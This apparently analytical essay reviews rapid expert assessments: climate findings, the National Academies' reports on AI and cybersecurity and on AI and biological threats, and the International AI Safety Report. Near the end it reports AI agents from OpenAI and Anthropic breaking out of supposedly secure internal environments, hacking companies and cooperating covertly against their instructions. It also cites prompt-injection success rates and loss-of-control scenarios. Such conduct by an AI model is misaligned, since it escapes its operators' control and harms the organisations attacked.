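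The committee could be both quick and firm because scientists had already studied the question for decades. The IPCC had finished its sixth assessment in 2023, and the US government had published a national climate assessment the same year. The members had to check whether newer evidence changed the picture, and it mostly strengthened the case. Their question was also narrow. They had to judge whether the gases do harm, not what the government should do about them or how much that would cost. Much of an 18-month study of a new hazard goes to establishing facts that this committee could look up.

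The Academies also paid for the work themselves. This avoided the usual contracting delay but made the study easier to attack politically, because they had no request from the administration to show that somebody in government wanted the answer. James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, called the study a partisan attempt to undermine the administration. He demanded documents about how the Academies had decided to do it, paid for it and picked its members.

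Comer was right that the Academies chose to enter a current political dispute. They normally wait to be asked for advice, and this change will make some Republicans trust them less. His objection is weaker as a criticism of the science. The EPA had invited comments from anyone, and advice submitted after the deadline would have been useless. The members' politics are also unlikely to explain the conclusion, because earlier assessments by other people, under governments of both parties, had already largely reached it.

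The EPA repealed the finding anyway, in February 2026. It based its final decision on the legal argument that the Clean Air Act does not give it the power to regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change, rather than on the scientific objections in its proposal. The Academies' review may have helped persuade the agency to drop those objections, since it would have made them hard to defend in court. But many other scientists had also sent in criticisms, and the EPA may have preferred the legal argument from the start because it would limit what later administrations could do. The Academies' advice was timely and well supported, but the EPA decided that it did not have to settle the scientific question.

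### The Energy Department's rival report

The EPA's proposal had drawn on another fast report. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, had picked its five authors: John Christy, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick, Roy Spencer and Judith Curry, the critic of the IPCC's sea-level forecasts. All five were sceptical of mainstream conclusions about the dangers of climate change. They wrote the draft in about two months, and the energy department published it on the day the EPA announced its proposal. They argued that warming would probably do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive policies to prevent it could do more harm than good. More than 85 climate scientists answered with a rebuttal of over 400 pages.

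The five authors had roughly as much time as Tilghman's committee but differed in how they were chosen and who checked their work. The department did not balance the group with scientists who held the mainstream view, the group met in private, and only the department's own reviewers saw the draft before release.

Two environmental organisations sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires groups that advise the government to have balanced membership and hold open meetings. The department dissolved the group in early September 2025 and argued that the law did not apply to it. William Young, a federal judge in Massachusetts, rejected that argument later that month and ruled in January 2026 that the department had broken the law. The EPA stated in its final decision that it was not relying on the group's report.

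The same Act contains the 1997 rules that open the Academies' information-gathering meetings to the public. Tilghman's committee worked under them and still finished in 41 days, so a need for speed does not explain the Energy Department's secrecy.

### Three authors on AI and cyberattacks

The evidence on AI and cybersecurity was far less settled. The Academies gave the subject to three specialists: Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University, former Microsoft engineer Paul England, and Giovanni Vigna of the University of California, Santa Barbara. They took sole responsibility for the content of their paper, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, which came out on 24 June 2026.

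A family foundation's gift paid for the work on AI cyberattacks. The gift also supports a permanent National Academies programme, *Rapid Response to Emerging Science, Engineering, and Medicine Challenges*, which is meant to deliver advice in "weeks to a few months". As with the climate study, the Academies could start without waiting for a sponsor, but no official had requested the advice or committed to reading it.

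The Academies have not published a start date for the paper, but its references show that the authors consulted some online sources on 17 April, 68 days before its release. They had probably started earlier. Bliss told ASU News in *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* that the capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic AI model, emerged while they were working, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* dates the model's announcement to 7 April. The paper therefore took at least ten weeks, and probably longer, compared with under six for the climate study.

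It was fairly up to date when it appeared. Its latest source dates from 2 June, 22 days before release. At the growth rates the UN's AI panel reported, the length of tasks AI can handle would have grown by only 7% to 13% in that time.

Bliss and colleagues expected AI to favour attackers in the near term and thought it might favour defenders later. An attacker needs to find only one weakness, while defenders have to protect everything. AI can speed up most steps of an attack, such as searching for flaws, writing code to exploit them and deceiving employees. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, but it does much less to speed up testing a repair and installing it on many connected systems without breaking, for example, a hospital's computers. Over a longer period defenders could gain, because they can see the inside of their own systems and could have AI check and repair them continuously.

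The three authors also judged that there is no widely accepted way to measure how good AI systems are at attack or defence, or to track how those abilities change. They thought that restricting access to the best models, or exports of the hardware that runs them, would gain time but not last.

They gave no probabilities and did not define "near term", which makes their forecast about attackers very hard to refute. They may also have overstated how much the field agrees with it. In a survey of experts reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 57% said AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term. A health official shown that result would want to know what the other 43% thought. More than eight in ten of the same experts thought AI would very likely improve every kind of defence they were asked about.

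### Policy advice in all but name

The statement of task in the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) excludes "formal findings, conclusions, recommendations, or policy advice", but it includes the question of what steps governments and private organisations might take in response.

The paper resolved this tension by giving advice in general terms. It said that organisations "will need to adopt stronger security practices", that governments might revisit financial disclosure rules, and that "acting responsibly, but acting, is the only viable path". These statements read as recommendations, but unlike formal recommendations they do not say which agency should act. An official who agreed with them would still have to work out whether the Treasury or the Department of Homeland Security was responsible.

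The text had little institutional backing, and readers could easily miss this. According to the National Academies, five outside experts reviewed a draft, but nobody asked them to endorse the conclusions and they did not see the final version. A consensus study gets much the same review, but it has far more authors than the three who wrote this text. The Academies' press release, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), attributed the judgements to "a new rapid expert consultation from the National Academies", which a busy reader would probably take for the view of the institution.

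### The complaint about developers' claims

*The National Academies Launders Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, was the most hostile response. It accused the Academies of passing off Anthropic's marketing as fact. According to the post, the Academies plotted a score of 83.1% for Mythos on CyberGym, a test of whether AI can reproduce known software flaws, and attributed the figure to the 2025 paper that introduced the test, although Anthropic had produced it later.

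If the blog describes the chart correctly, its criticism is fair. A 2025 paper cannot be the source of a score for a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, and readers should know when a company has evaluated its own product. The criticism is stronger because the publication containing the chart warns that the field has no accepted way to measure such abilities. Its references do, however, include pages by Anthropic and OpenAI about their own models.

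The references also include academic tests of AI agents, a report by the software maker Mozilla on using AI to find flaws in its browser, and an investigation of one attacker who used two AI systems against nine government agencies. The main argument, that attackers can speed up more of their work than defenders can, would still hold without the Mythos score.

The blog's own evidence also weakens its conclusion. It reports that small, freely available models have reproduced many of the flaws credited to Mythos, in one case on a single consumer graphics card. If so, Mythos is less special than Anthropic claimed, but far more people can find such flaws. That increases the near-term danger and supports the argument that restricting access to a few models cannot work for long.

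More time would not have fully solved the problem. When a company gives only selected partners access to a model, outside experts must either rely on what the company and those partners report or leave the model out. The paper could at least have labelled each figure with who measured it, which takes minutes.

### The judgements since June

*AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026) reported, the day before the Academies' paper was released, that an international alliance of intelligence agencies expected AI models to be able to launch overwhelming cyberattacks within months. Since a similar warning was already public, the Academies' paper mainly added an explanation of why attackers might gain first.

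Events since then mostly fit that explanation. In November the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) released a letter from Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Michael Rounds, a Republican. They wrote that AI had uncovered serious, decades-old flaws in PHP, a programming language used by millions of websites, and that governments and companies had shut down sites for repairs. Banks reported AI agents getting into customers' accounts, and in some cases could not tell whether the customer had sent them. The senators noted that even when a repair exists, installing it across connected systems can take weeks or months, which is the bottleneck Bliss and colleagues had described.

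The PHP case does not show that attackers are winning, however, because finding the flaws also allowed the owners of those websites to fix them. Someone may also have already exploited a flaw that has existed for decades. The damage depends on whether attackers exploited each website before its owner fixed it, and the senators give no figures for that.

Other specialists think the alarm is excessive. In September, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that experts believed established security measures could largely control the new risks. This view is closer to the Academies' paper than the headline suggests, because Bliss and colleagues also wanted organisations to get basic security right. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a February attack in which a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords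 and no second login check. The attack supports both views, because AI made the attacker more dangerous and ordinary precautions might well have stopped the break-in.

The judgement about measurement has held up best. GAO's assessment, published in November after its own multi-day meeting of experts, also found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defence. Without such criteria, the forecast about attackers is difficult to check, because a run of bad incidents might mean that attackers have gained an advantage, or that more people are looking for flaws and reporting them.

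The paper also left out cryptography, as a subject that might need separate treatment. So when an AI model found a new attack on part of the field in November, cryptographers had to assemble their own review.

There is little sign that any official changed course because of the paper. In a September article on the Academies' own website, *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, Kearney (2026) listed the paper among their recent work but named nobody who had used it. Five months after the paper came out, Cantwell and Rounds wrote about the same problem and asked for a national effort to use AI to find and repair flaws. They cited a think tank's proposal called Operation Patchlight, not the Academies. That proposal included a plan that a senator could ask an agency to carry out, while the Academies had told their authors not to write such a plan.

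Bliss told ASU News that she wants rapid assessments of AI to run continuously, alongside slower studies. The two Covid-19 letters on surfaces, 12 days apart, show that the Academies can revisit a question quickly when a group is already in place. For cybersecurity, repeated assessments would be most useful if each one tracked the same few numbers. One obvious choice is the time between the discovery of a serious flaw and effective protection against it, which Cantwell and Rounds want their national effort to shorten.

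## The Academies' 2025 study of AI and biological threats

The cyberattack paper gave only its three authors' own views. A year earlier, the Academies had conducted a full consensus study of AI and biological weapons, and they released the report in March 2025. One of its firmest statements was that no available AI tool could design a virus from scratch. Six months later, researchers announced that they had used AI to design 16 working viruses.

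### Sixteen months from order to report

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, called for a study of how AI might increase biological risks or help reduce them, and the Defense Department asked the Academies to do it. The sponsors briefed the committee on 21 June 2024, and the committee held three public meetings between August and October. The nearly eight months between the order and the briefing were probably spent agreeing on the contract and scope and appointing the committee. The study was finished less than nine months after the briefing, which is quick for a consensus study.

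The committee's 12 members came from universities, biotechnology companies, Microsoft and government laboratories, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, and Lynda Stuart, of the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, led the committee. Nine outside experts reviewed the draft. The committee was still consulting sources on 6 January 2025, so its newest evidence was about two months old at release.

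The government made several decisions without waiting for the report. In April 2024 it published a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. On 24 October 2024 the White House issued a national security memorandum on AI. The National Academies noted that the White House used it to direct the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to find out whether AI models could speed up the development of biological weapons. On 20 January 2025, before the report was delivered, the administration that had requested it left office and President Trump revoked the executive order.

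### The AI that the committee left out

The statement of task covered "AI-enabled biological tools", meaning software trained on biological data such as DNA and protein sequences. One example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The study excluded general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but the committee did consider language models with extra training in biology and the possibility that chatbots would one day operate the specialised tools. The committee used no classified information and did not attempt a threat assessment, so it could judge what the tools could do but not who might want to misuse them.

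A narrow question made sense. Designing a new organism and coaching a novice through a known procedure are different problems, and a committee tackling both would probably have needed much longer. Some specialists also worry more about biological tools than about chatbots. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explained a proposal to restrict some biological data and said that off-the-shelf chatbots were not the concern.

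The restriction meant that the committee had to set aside much of the direct evidence on AI and biological weapons, because most existing risk studies, as the National Academies acknowledged, had tested chatbots. In May 2025, about ten weeks after the report came out, Anthropic put extra safeguards on its new model, Claude Opus 4. The company had not shown that the model could help people with basic technical training make such weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent, which, like Claude Opus 4, was the kind of product the committee had excluded.

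The exclusion also weakened the committee's main reassurance, which was that making and testing a dangerous organism is hard and that better biological design tools do not remove this obstacle. A chatbot that answers a novice's practical questions might lower that obstacle. The committee recognised that future AI agents could reduce the hands-on knowledge an attacker needs, but it did not assess the chatbots people were already using, so its study covers only part of what AI adds to the biological threat.

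Officials could easily have missed that the committee had left chatbots out. The Academies' news release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), refers throughout to "AI-enabled biological tools" but never mentions the exclusion.

### Toxins, modified pathogens and new viruses

The committee separately graded three possible misuses of AI in biology, which the National Academies set out in the report's summary.

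The study judged that available tools could already design toxins and redesign known ones, but that the harm would probably be local, since toxins do not spread from person to person. It also warned that redesigned toxins might get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* supports this warning, reporting that Microsoft found AI-generated toxic protein sequences had passed these checks and that suppliers needed software patches.

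The committee was less definite about the use of AI tools to make existing pathogens more harmful. It said the tools "may be capable" of modelling particular features linked to disease severity, but the data were sparse and often unreliable, and the biology was complicated.

The committee wrote that no available tool "currently possesses the capability to design a virus de novo", and it knew of no datasets that could train such a tool. It added that this capability, if developed, would be the most significant way AI could increase the risk of an epidemic or pandemic.

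The study based the last two judgements mostly on what data is available to train AI models. AlphaFold learned from about 200,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, each an example of the answer the model had to produce. Virologists have huge numbers of genetic sequences, including more than 15 million from the Covid-19 virus alone, but they have measured how the virus behaves for only a small fraction of them. An AI model trained only on the sequences can learn what a virus's genes usually look like, but not which changes would make the virus spread faster or evade immunity. Those traits also depend on many genes acting together and on the person infected.

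The committee supported this with the example of the harmless viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Scientists have unusually good data on which human cells these viruses enter, but they could not just ask an AI model for a virus that would enter a different kind of cell. They had to generate many designs and test them in repeated rounds.

Grading the three misuses separately was more useful than a single statement about "biological risk" would have been. But the committee gave no probabilities and did not estimate how long "currently" would last. Other specialists were more willing to predict the direction of change. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), published while the committee was at work, described similar limits, including models that gave only a blurry picture of new bacterial genomes, but said that capabilities were "likely to accelerate". The committee also expected progress,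 which is why it recommended monitoring, but an official planning a budget could not tell whether to expect that progress in one year or ten.

### The AI-generated phages

The virus result appeared in September 2025 as a preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. *Science* published the peer-reviewed version 11 months later, on 6 August 2026.

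In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used two versions of Evo, an AI model that learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. They chose a small, well-studied phage as a template and trained Evo further on about 15,000 of its relatives. The New York Times (2026) reported that Evo generated some 700,000 candidate genomes. The researchers made 285 of the most promising in the laboratory, and 16 produced working phages. Some multiplied faster than the template. A mixture of the new phages also overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the template, while a mixture of the template's natural relatives did not.

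These phages infect only *E. coli* and are no danger to people. The researchers had also kept viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and fungi out of Evo's original training data.

The senior researcher was Brian Hie of Stanford University, whom the Academies had hired as a consultant to the committee. In an appendix to the committee's report, *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design*, Hie (2025) had described AI modelling of genomes as "currently less mature" than the work on proteins and listed the first version of Evo among the notable models. The Academies had therefore consulted one of the people best placed to know what was coming, so lack of access to the leading researchers does not explain why the statement about viruses became outdated so quickly.

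### Was the statement overtaken in six months?

The committee wrote that no AI tool could design a virus, which Fuller's release put as a "novel" or "completely new" virus. On a plain reading, researchers then did this when they used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that nobody had found in nature. The most unusual genome was only about 93% similar to any known one, and some guidelines treat anything below 95% as a new species of phage. The National Academies had also stated in a chart that AI had so far overcome no hurdles beyond designing molecules. Designing a phage goes well beyond that, because its 11 genes must work together for it to infect a cell, copy itself and get out again.

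The statement about data looks worse. The phage genomes used to train Evo were already public, and the first version of Evo existed before the committee finished. Part of the capability was therefore probably there in March 2025, although nobody had yet shown it. It is much easier for a committee to establish that nobody has done something than that a tool can't do it, because the second answer may change when a skilled team spends a few months on further training and testing. The report could have said that nobody had yet designed a working virus with AI, which would have remained true as a description of March 2025.

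The committee's defenders can point to its definition of "de novo" as design without an existing example. King and colleagues had an example, and they contrasted their method with "fully de novo sequence generation". Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford who took no part in the work, told The New York Times that the phages were not radically new and relied on the same biology as natural ones.

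The committee also worded its formal conclusion more narrowly than its summary, saying that AI tools could not be used to design and build agents that spread and have "epidemic or pandemic potential". King and colleagues did not test that conclusion, because their viruses infect bacteria. They had no need to predict how a virus would affect a person or pass between people, which the committee thought there were not enough data to do. They also needed a lot of laboratory work, since 269 of the 285 designs failed. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* likewise concluded that King and colleagues' study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus.

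This defence works for the formal conclusion, which still stands on this evidence. It works less well for the sentence in the summary, because few officials would have guessed that "de novo" excluded work from a template. The distinction also matters less for security than for biology, since somebody trying to cause harm could start from a known virus too. The committee had a category for modified pathogens, but in that category it mainly asked whether AI could identify one or a few harmful changes. Rewriting a whole genome using an existing one as a template fell between such modification and design from scratch, and the committee had not said how worrying it would be.

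The phage result also leaves unclear how soon the formal conclusion might stop being true. Crook said that researchers would have to try other groups of viruses to see whether Evo did as well with them. Allison Berke of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Scientific American that nobody has a good sense of how quickly early signs of viral design would turn into full capability. The Academies have a rule against revising old reports, so neither point can be added to the original, which still describes what tools can "currently" do.

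### Advice that waits for an observation

Besides describing present tools, the committee recommended an "if-then" strategy. Under this strategy, experts agree in advance which observations should worry them and what to do when one occurs, instead of forecasting when AI will become dangerous.

The strategy started with data. The committee reasoned that a model cannot learn a skill without suitable examples, so a new dataset should give early warning of a new capability. If researchers collected dataset "x", the government would watch for capability "y", and if that appeared, it would watch for output "z". The government would also set thresholds, and crossing one would start a fresh assessment of the risk and of ways to reduce it. The National Academies gave four examples:

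| If this appears | Then do this |
|---|---|
| Clear links between viruses' genetic sequences and the severity of disease | Test whether AI models can predict or design severity |
| Good data joining viruses' family trees to records of how they spread | Look for new AI models of transmissibility that people could misuse |
| AI models that infer from sequences how pathogens cause disease and spread | Watch for attempts to make existing pathogens worse |
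| AI models that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus" | Assess the risk of weapons development |

None of these responses restricts research. Jason McLellan, a vaccine researcher, had told the committee that scientists working on an mpox vaccine lost several weeks because AlphaFold 3's developers had blocked its use on certain viruses. Under the if-then strategy, the government would spend little until something happened, and would then begin by finding out how serious it was.

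### Did the phages meet the condition?

The phage result comes close to the last row of the table. The phages were "replication-competent", meaning they could copy themselves. They were also new in the sense that nobody had found them in nature. Unlike the committee's formal conclusion, the row is not limited to viruses that infect people.

The committee did not say whether "predictably" referred to single designs or to batches, which makes the word doubtful. Only 5.6% of the designs worked, so the researchers could not predict whether any particular one would. But if each design had an independent 5.6% chance of working, a batch of 50 would contain at least one working phage about 94% of the time (1 − 0.944⁵⁰).

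A generous reading of the condition makes more sense, because the response was only an assessment and a false alarm would have taken up some experts' time. The assessors might well have found that the phages raised no weapons concern, and then specified which results with other viruses would. Under the generous reading, the condition was met in September 2025.

The committee was wise to include conditions about models as well as data. An agency that watched only for new datasets would have missed the advance by King and colleagues, who used genomes that were already available. Their advance came from the model, the further training and the testing. Berke also said that experts do not know how training data translate into capability, for example whether a model would need data on a specific virus to recreate it or could work it out from a broader collection.

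### Who was supposed to respond

The recommendation was addressed to the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept biosecurity among its concerns. Somebody could therefore still have acted on the recommendation, although the order behind the study was no longer in force.

The coverage of the phage study mentions no reassessment by either body. The Defense Department may have made one in secret, but if so, it did not help the scientists. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised the phage researchers for leaving dangerous viruses out of Evo's training and told The New York Times that "they don't get any guidance from anywhere on what they should be doing". In a commentary quoted by Common Dreams, Hanke and Thomas Inglesby wrote that the ability to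 compose viral genomes with AI now exists but "the governance to safely steer it does not".

NIH announced a new policy on high-risk biological research in late July 2026, ten months after the preprint. The policy bars experiments that would make biological agents more harmful. The agency says it does not prohibit computer-based work, such as generating viral DNA with AI, unless that work involves an "entity of concern". Hanke pointed out that there is no agreed way to decide whether a virus nobody has seen before belongs in that category. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, who had reviewed the committee's draft, told Scientific American that rules for laboratories and dangerous pathogens already exist, and that the challenge is to connect them to biology that people design on a computer.

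Berke thought American lawmakers were waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before acting. Conditional advice is meant to prevent this by getting people to agree on a response before one occurs.

AI companies have used conditional rules more effectively. Anthropic's policy had tied stronger safeguards to what a model might be able to do, so when the company could not rule out dangerous capabilities in May 2025, it knew which safeguards to apply. Anthropic both ran the tests and had to act on the results, but it also wrote the thresholds and could change them. Harvard's Belfer Center considers such frameworks useful but criticises them for being voluntary and not standardised.

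Later proposals for regulation also focus on data, though the committee may not have inspired them. The framework that Pannu helped write would keep most biological data open and restrict a narrow band, such as data linking a virus's genes to its transmissibility or its ability to evade immunity. These data are close to those in the first two rows of the committee's table, but the committee would only watch what people do with them. The framework also highlights a tension in the committee's advice. The committee urged the government to build large public datasets for training biological AI, but it also treated some new datasets as a warning sign. It suggested weighing risks against benefits but did not say which data should stay private.

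The conditional advice has held up much better than the statement about viruses. The committee described the kind of result that would justify another look, and such a result appeared within six months. The committee deserves some credit for that, although conditional advice with no date is hard to prove wrong. Anyone who quotes the statement about viruses now has to explain the phages, but officials can still use the table.

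The recommendation was weak on what should happen once its condition was met. The committee asked two agencies to develop a strategy and left the thresholds to them, so strictly speaking it recommended that somebody else write the conditional advice. The Asilomar scientists had good reason to notice when they met their own conditions, because they stood to gain from it, but nobody in the government had a comparable reason to notice the phages. Without knowing more about AI, the committee could have asked for a named office to publish an assessment within, say, 90 days of a qualifying result, and defined "predictably" as a success rate.

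## The International AI Safety Report

The Academies could not add the AI-designed phages to their biology report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described them five months after the preprint, because they were writing the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which comes out about once a year. The report is modelled on the IPCC's climate assessments, but it takes much less time to write and governments do not approve its text.

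Governments agreed to the project in November 2023 at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They wanted a shared scientific account of what the most advanced AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well the available safeguards work. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. According to the UK government's web page on the first edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Britain will provide the secretariat until the countries agree on a permanent home.

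### The chair decides

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for producing the report. Bengio picks the writers and has the final say on scope and wording. An advisory panel, nominated by governments and international organisations, meets at least twice during each report and comments on drafts. If its members cannot agree on a point, Bengio settles it. The writers may not recommend policies.

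More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists read early drafts. A complete draft then went to the panel, and also to a group of senior researchers, companies and civil-society organisations. The panel members, nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations, gave "technical feedback only".

Bengio said in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the IPCC had inspired the project. Governments can block or soften sentences in an IPCC summary, but not in the AI report. The disadvantage is that a minister who dislikes a sentence in the AI report can truthfully say that their country never agreed to it. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) also thought that negotiating a text has political value of its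 own, because the negotiators go on to work on AI policy elsewhere.

The arrangement is closer to that of the old Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff wrote the reports while outside experts commented without endorsing them. According to a disclaimer in the first full edition, Bengio is responsible for the text, but the report does not represent his own views or those of any other contributor or government. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl were less careful in an article, where they wrote that the report had the "backing of 30 countries". A reader could easily take that to mean that 30 governments agreed with it.

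### Keeping a yearly report up to date

An interim report appeared in May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit and in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before the summit in India.

Work on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3, which did much better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming, science and abstract reasoning. Bengio (2025) discussed the results in *International AI Safety Report*, in a two-page note under his own name that he placed before the key findings and referred to in later footnotes. He wrote that one result was a breakthrough on a test that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind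 that AI had become more capable since the experts assessed its risks. He left those assessments unchanged because there was no public information yet about how o3 performed outside tests.

This was a cheap and honest solution. An Academies committee could not have done the same after review.

By the autumn of 2025, a note was no longer enough. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the first of two short supplements called Key Updates, that significant changes in AI can happen within months and sometimes weeks. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl added that people soon take new abilities for granted, which makes it hard to judge how fast AI is improving. In January 2025, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were a recent development with uncertain implications.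 By October, millions of people used them every day.

The first update, published in October, covered capabilities and risks. In November, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) covered safeguards in *International AI Safety Report*. They reported that attackers who hid malicious instructions in a model's input could still succeed about half the time, given ten tries.

The updates probably had less outside checking. The panel commented on both, but the first update lists only five other people who commented, and the second lists three. The 2026 edition lists nearly 50 organisations and about 70 individual reviewers. Less checking seems reasonable for a short paper that mostly reports new results, but it would be less so for a new judgement about how dangerous AI is.

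By contrast, Stanford University's AI100 project, which is meant to run for a century, publishes a panel report only every five years, most recently in 2016, 2021 and November 2026. The 2021 report came out more than a year before ChatGPT and was still the latest one four years after ChatGPT's release. Five years is a sensible interval for studying slow changes in education or the law, but it is far too long for statements about what AI can do. If the length of task that AI can handle doubled every seven months, it would grow about 380-fold between reports (2^(60/7)).

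### One dissenter

Under the rules, the writers should say where experts agree and explain where and why they disagree. A panel member who still objects to a near-final draft can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim report, included a page headed "Differing views". Both entries came from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland. He found the tone too negative and worried that policymakers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted later editions to assess how generative AI affects education, public information and democracy, and he called the neglect of human-rights assessments a significant omission. Neither full edition lists such a page in its table of contents.

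Seoighe's objections concerned tone and coverage, not any fact or probability. The panel members came from China, the United States and about 30 other places, so they very likely had some factual disagreements about AI. They probably objected so little because nobody asked them to endorse the text, and because the writers had already described the main disputes in neutral terms.

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report used "loss of control" to mean hypothetical future scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It reported broad consensus that AI at the time was not capable of this. According to the report, some experts thought loss of control was implausible within the next several years, others thought it was likely, and a third group gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because it could be so severe.

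An official could learn from this that experts agreed about the present but not the near future. But the executive summary omitted how many experts held each view, and their reasons. "Likely" means at least 66% on the IPCC's scale, and "implausible" presumably means a few per cent at most, so the three views cover most of the range from 0 to 100%. The third view also mixes a probability with a judgement about what is worth worrying about, so two experts who both put the chance at 3% could end up in different groups.

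Bengio and colleagues reported a different dispute more clearly in the 2026 edition. In a pilot study, forecasters had estimated how likely it was that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting events. Medians hide the disagreement within each group, but they do show officials how far apart the two groups are. For AI progress up to 2030, however, Bengio and colleagues described four scenarios, from a complete stall to AI that matches people at most mental work. They called all four plausible and gave no probabilities, so almost no outcome could prove them wrong.

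### How the figures aged

The article by Bengio and colleagues in October 2025 makes it easy to check how quickly figures from the start of that year went out of date:

| Measure | Around January 2025 | August to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software task that AI completes half the time | 40 minutes | Over 2 hours |
| FrontierMath, problems that take mathematicians hours or days | 10% | 25% |
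| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in over 100 fields | 5% | 25% |
| Known software flaws for which AI writes a working attack at the first attempt | Under 10% | Nearly 30% |

All four figures had more than doubled in under a year. Biological risk has no equally simple score, but the companies' precautions also increased. As of January 2025, one company had recently raised its best model's biological risk rating from low to medium. By that autumn, Google DeepMind had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in releasing a model with extra safeguards.

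The 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues listed several things that most experts agreed AI could not do, including solving maths and science problems that require novel insight. On 6 October 2026, eight months after the edition was published, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can find approximate solutions. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

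Another item on the list was independently carrying out projects that take several days. This was nearly out of date by December 2026, when the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A third item, writing text that almost never contains false statements, has held up better. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly.

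The forecasts for FrontierMath became outdated fastest. Experts had given even odds that AI would score 55% on the benchmark's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Seven months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra surpassed the 2030 forecast, scoring 97.6% on the revised version of the benchmark's hardest tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

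The trend in task length has been more reliable. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues said that task length had been doubling about every seven months. Starting from two hours in August 2025, that gives about ten hours in December 2026 (2 × 2^(16/7)), which fits what models could do by then. Someone who remembered only the two hours would have underestimated it by a factor of about five. Readers also had to notice the success rate, because the same edition gives the length as about half an hour for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time and just over two hours for those it completes half the time.

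### Which judgements about risk needed changing

Higher test scores do not necessarily change which risks governments should worry about, and several of the report's judgements about risk still look sound. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could give detailed help with the steps of making a biological weapon, but that nobody knew how much this raised the actual risk. A trial published the same month supports their caution. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices laboratory tasks and found that AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of them. Companies have released stronger models since, so the trial does not settle the question for 2026.

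The judgement about cyberattacks did need changing. Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out an entire attack by itself in the real world. They thought such attacks remained limited because AI lost track during long operations and could not recover from simple errors, so people still had to guide it. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure.

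The International AI Safety Report was accurate about what people had reported by the time it was written, but its explanation of why such attacks were limited was out of date within five months. It also classed cyberattacks as "malicious use", something that criminals and governments do with AI, whereas the agents at Hugging Face were acting against their instructions. Two of the defences it describes, blocking the accounts of known attackers and detecting suspicious requests, therefore do little about a company's own agents during a test.

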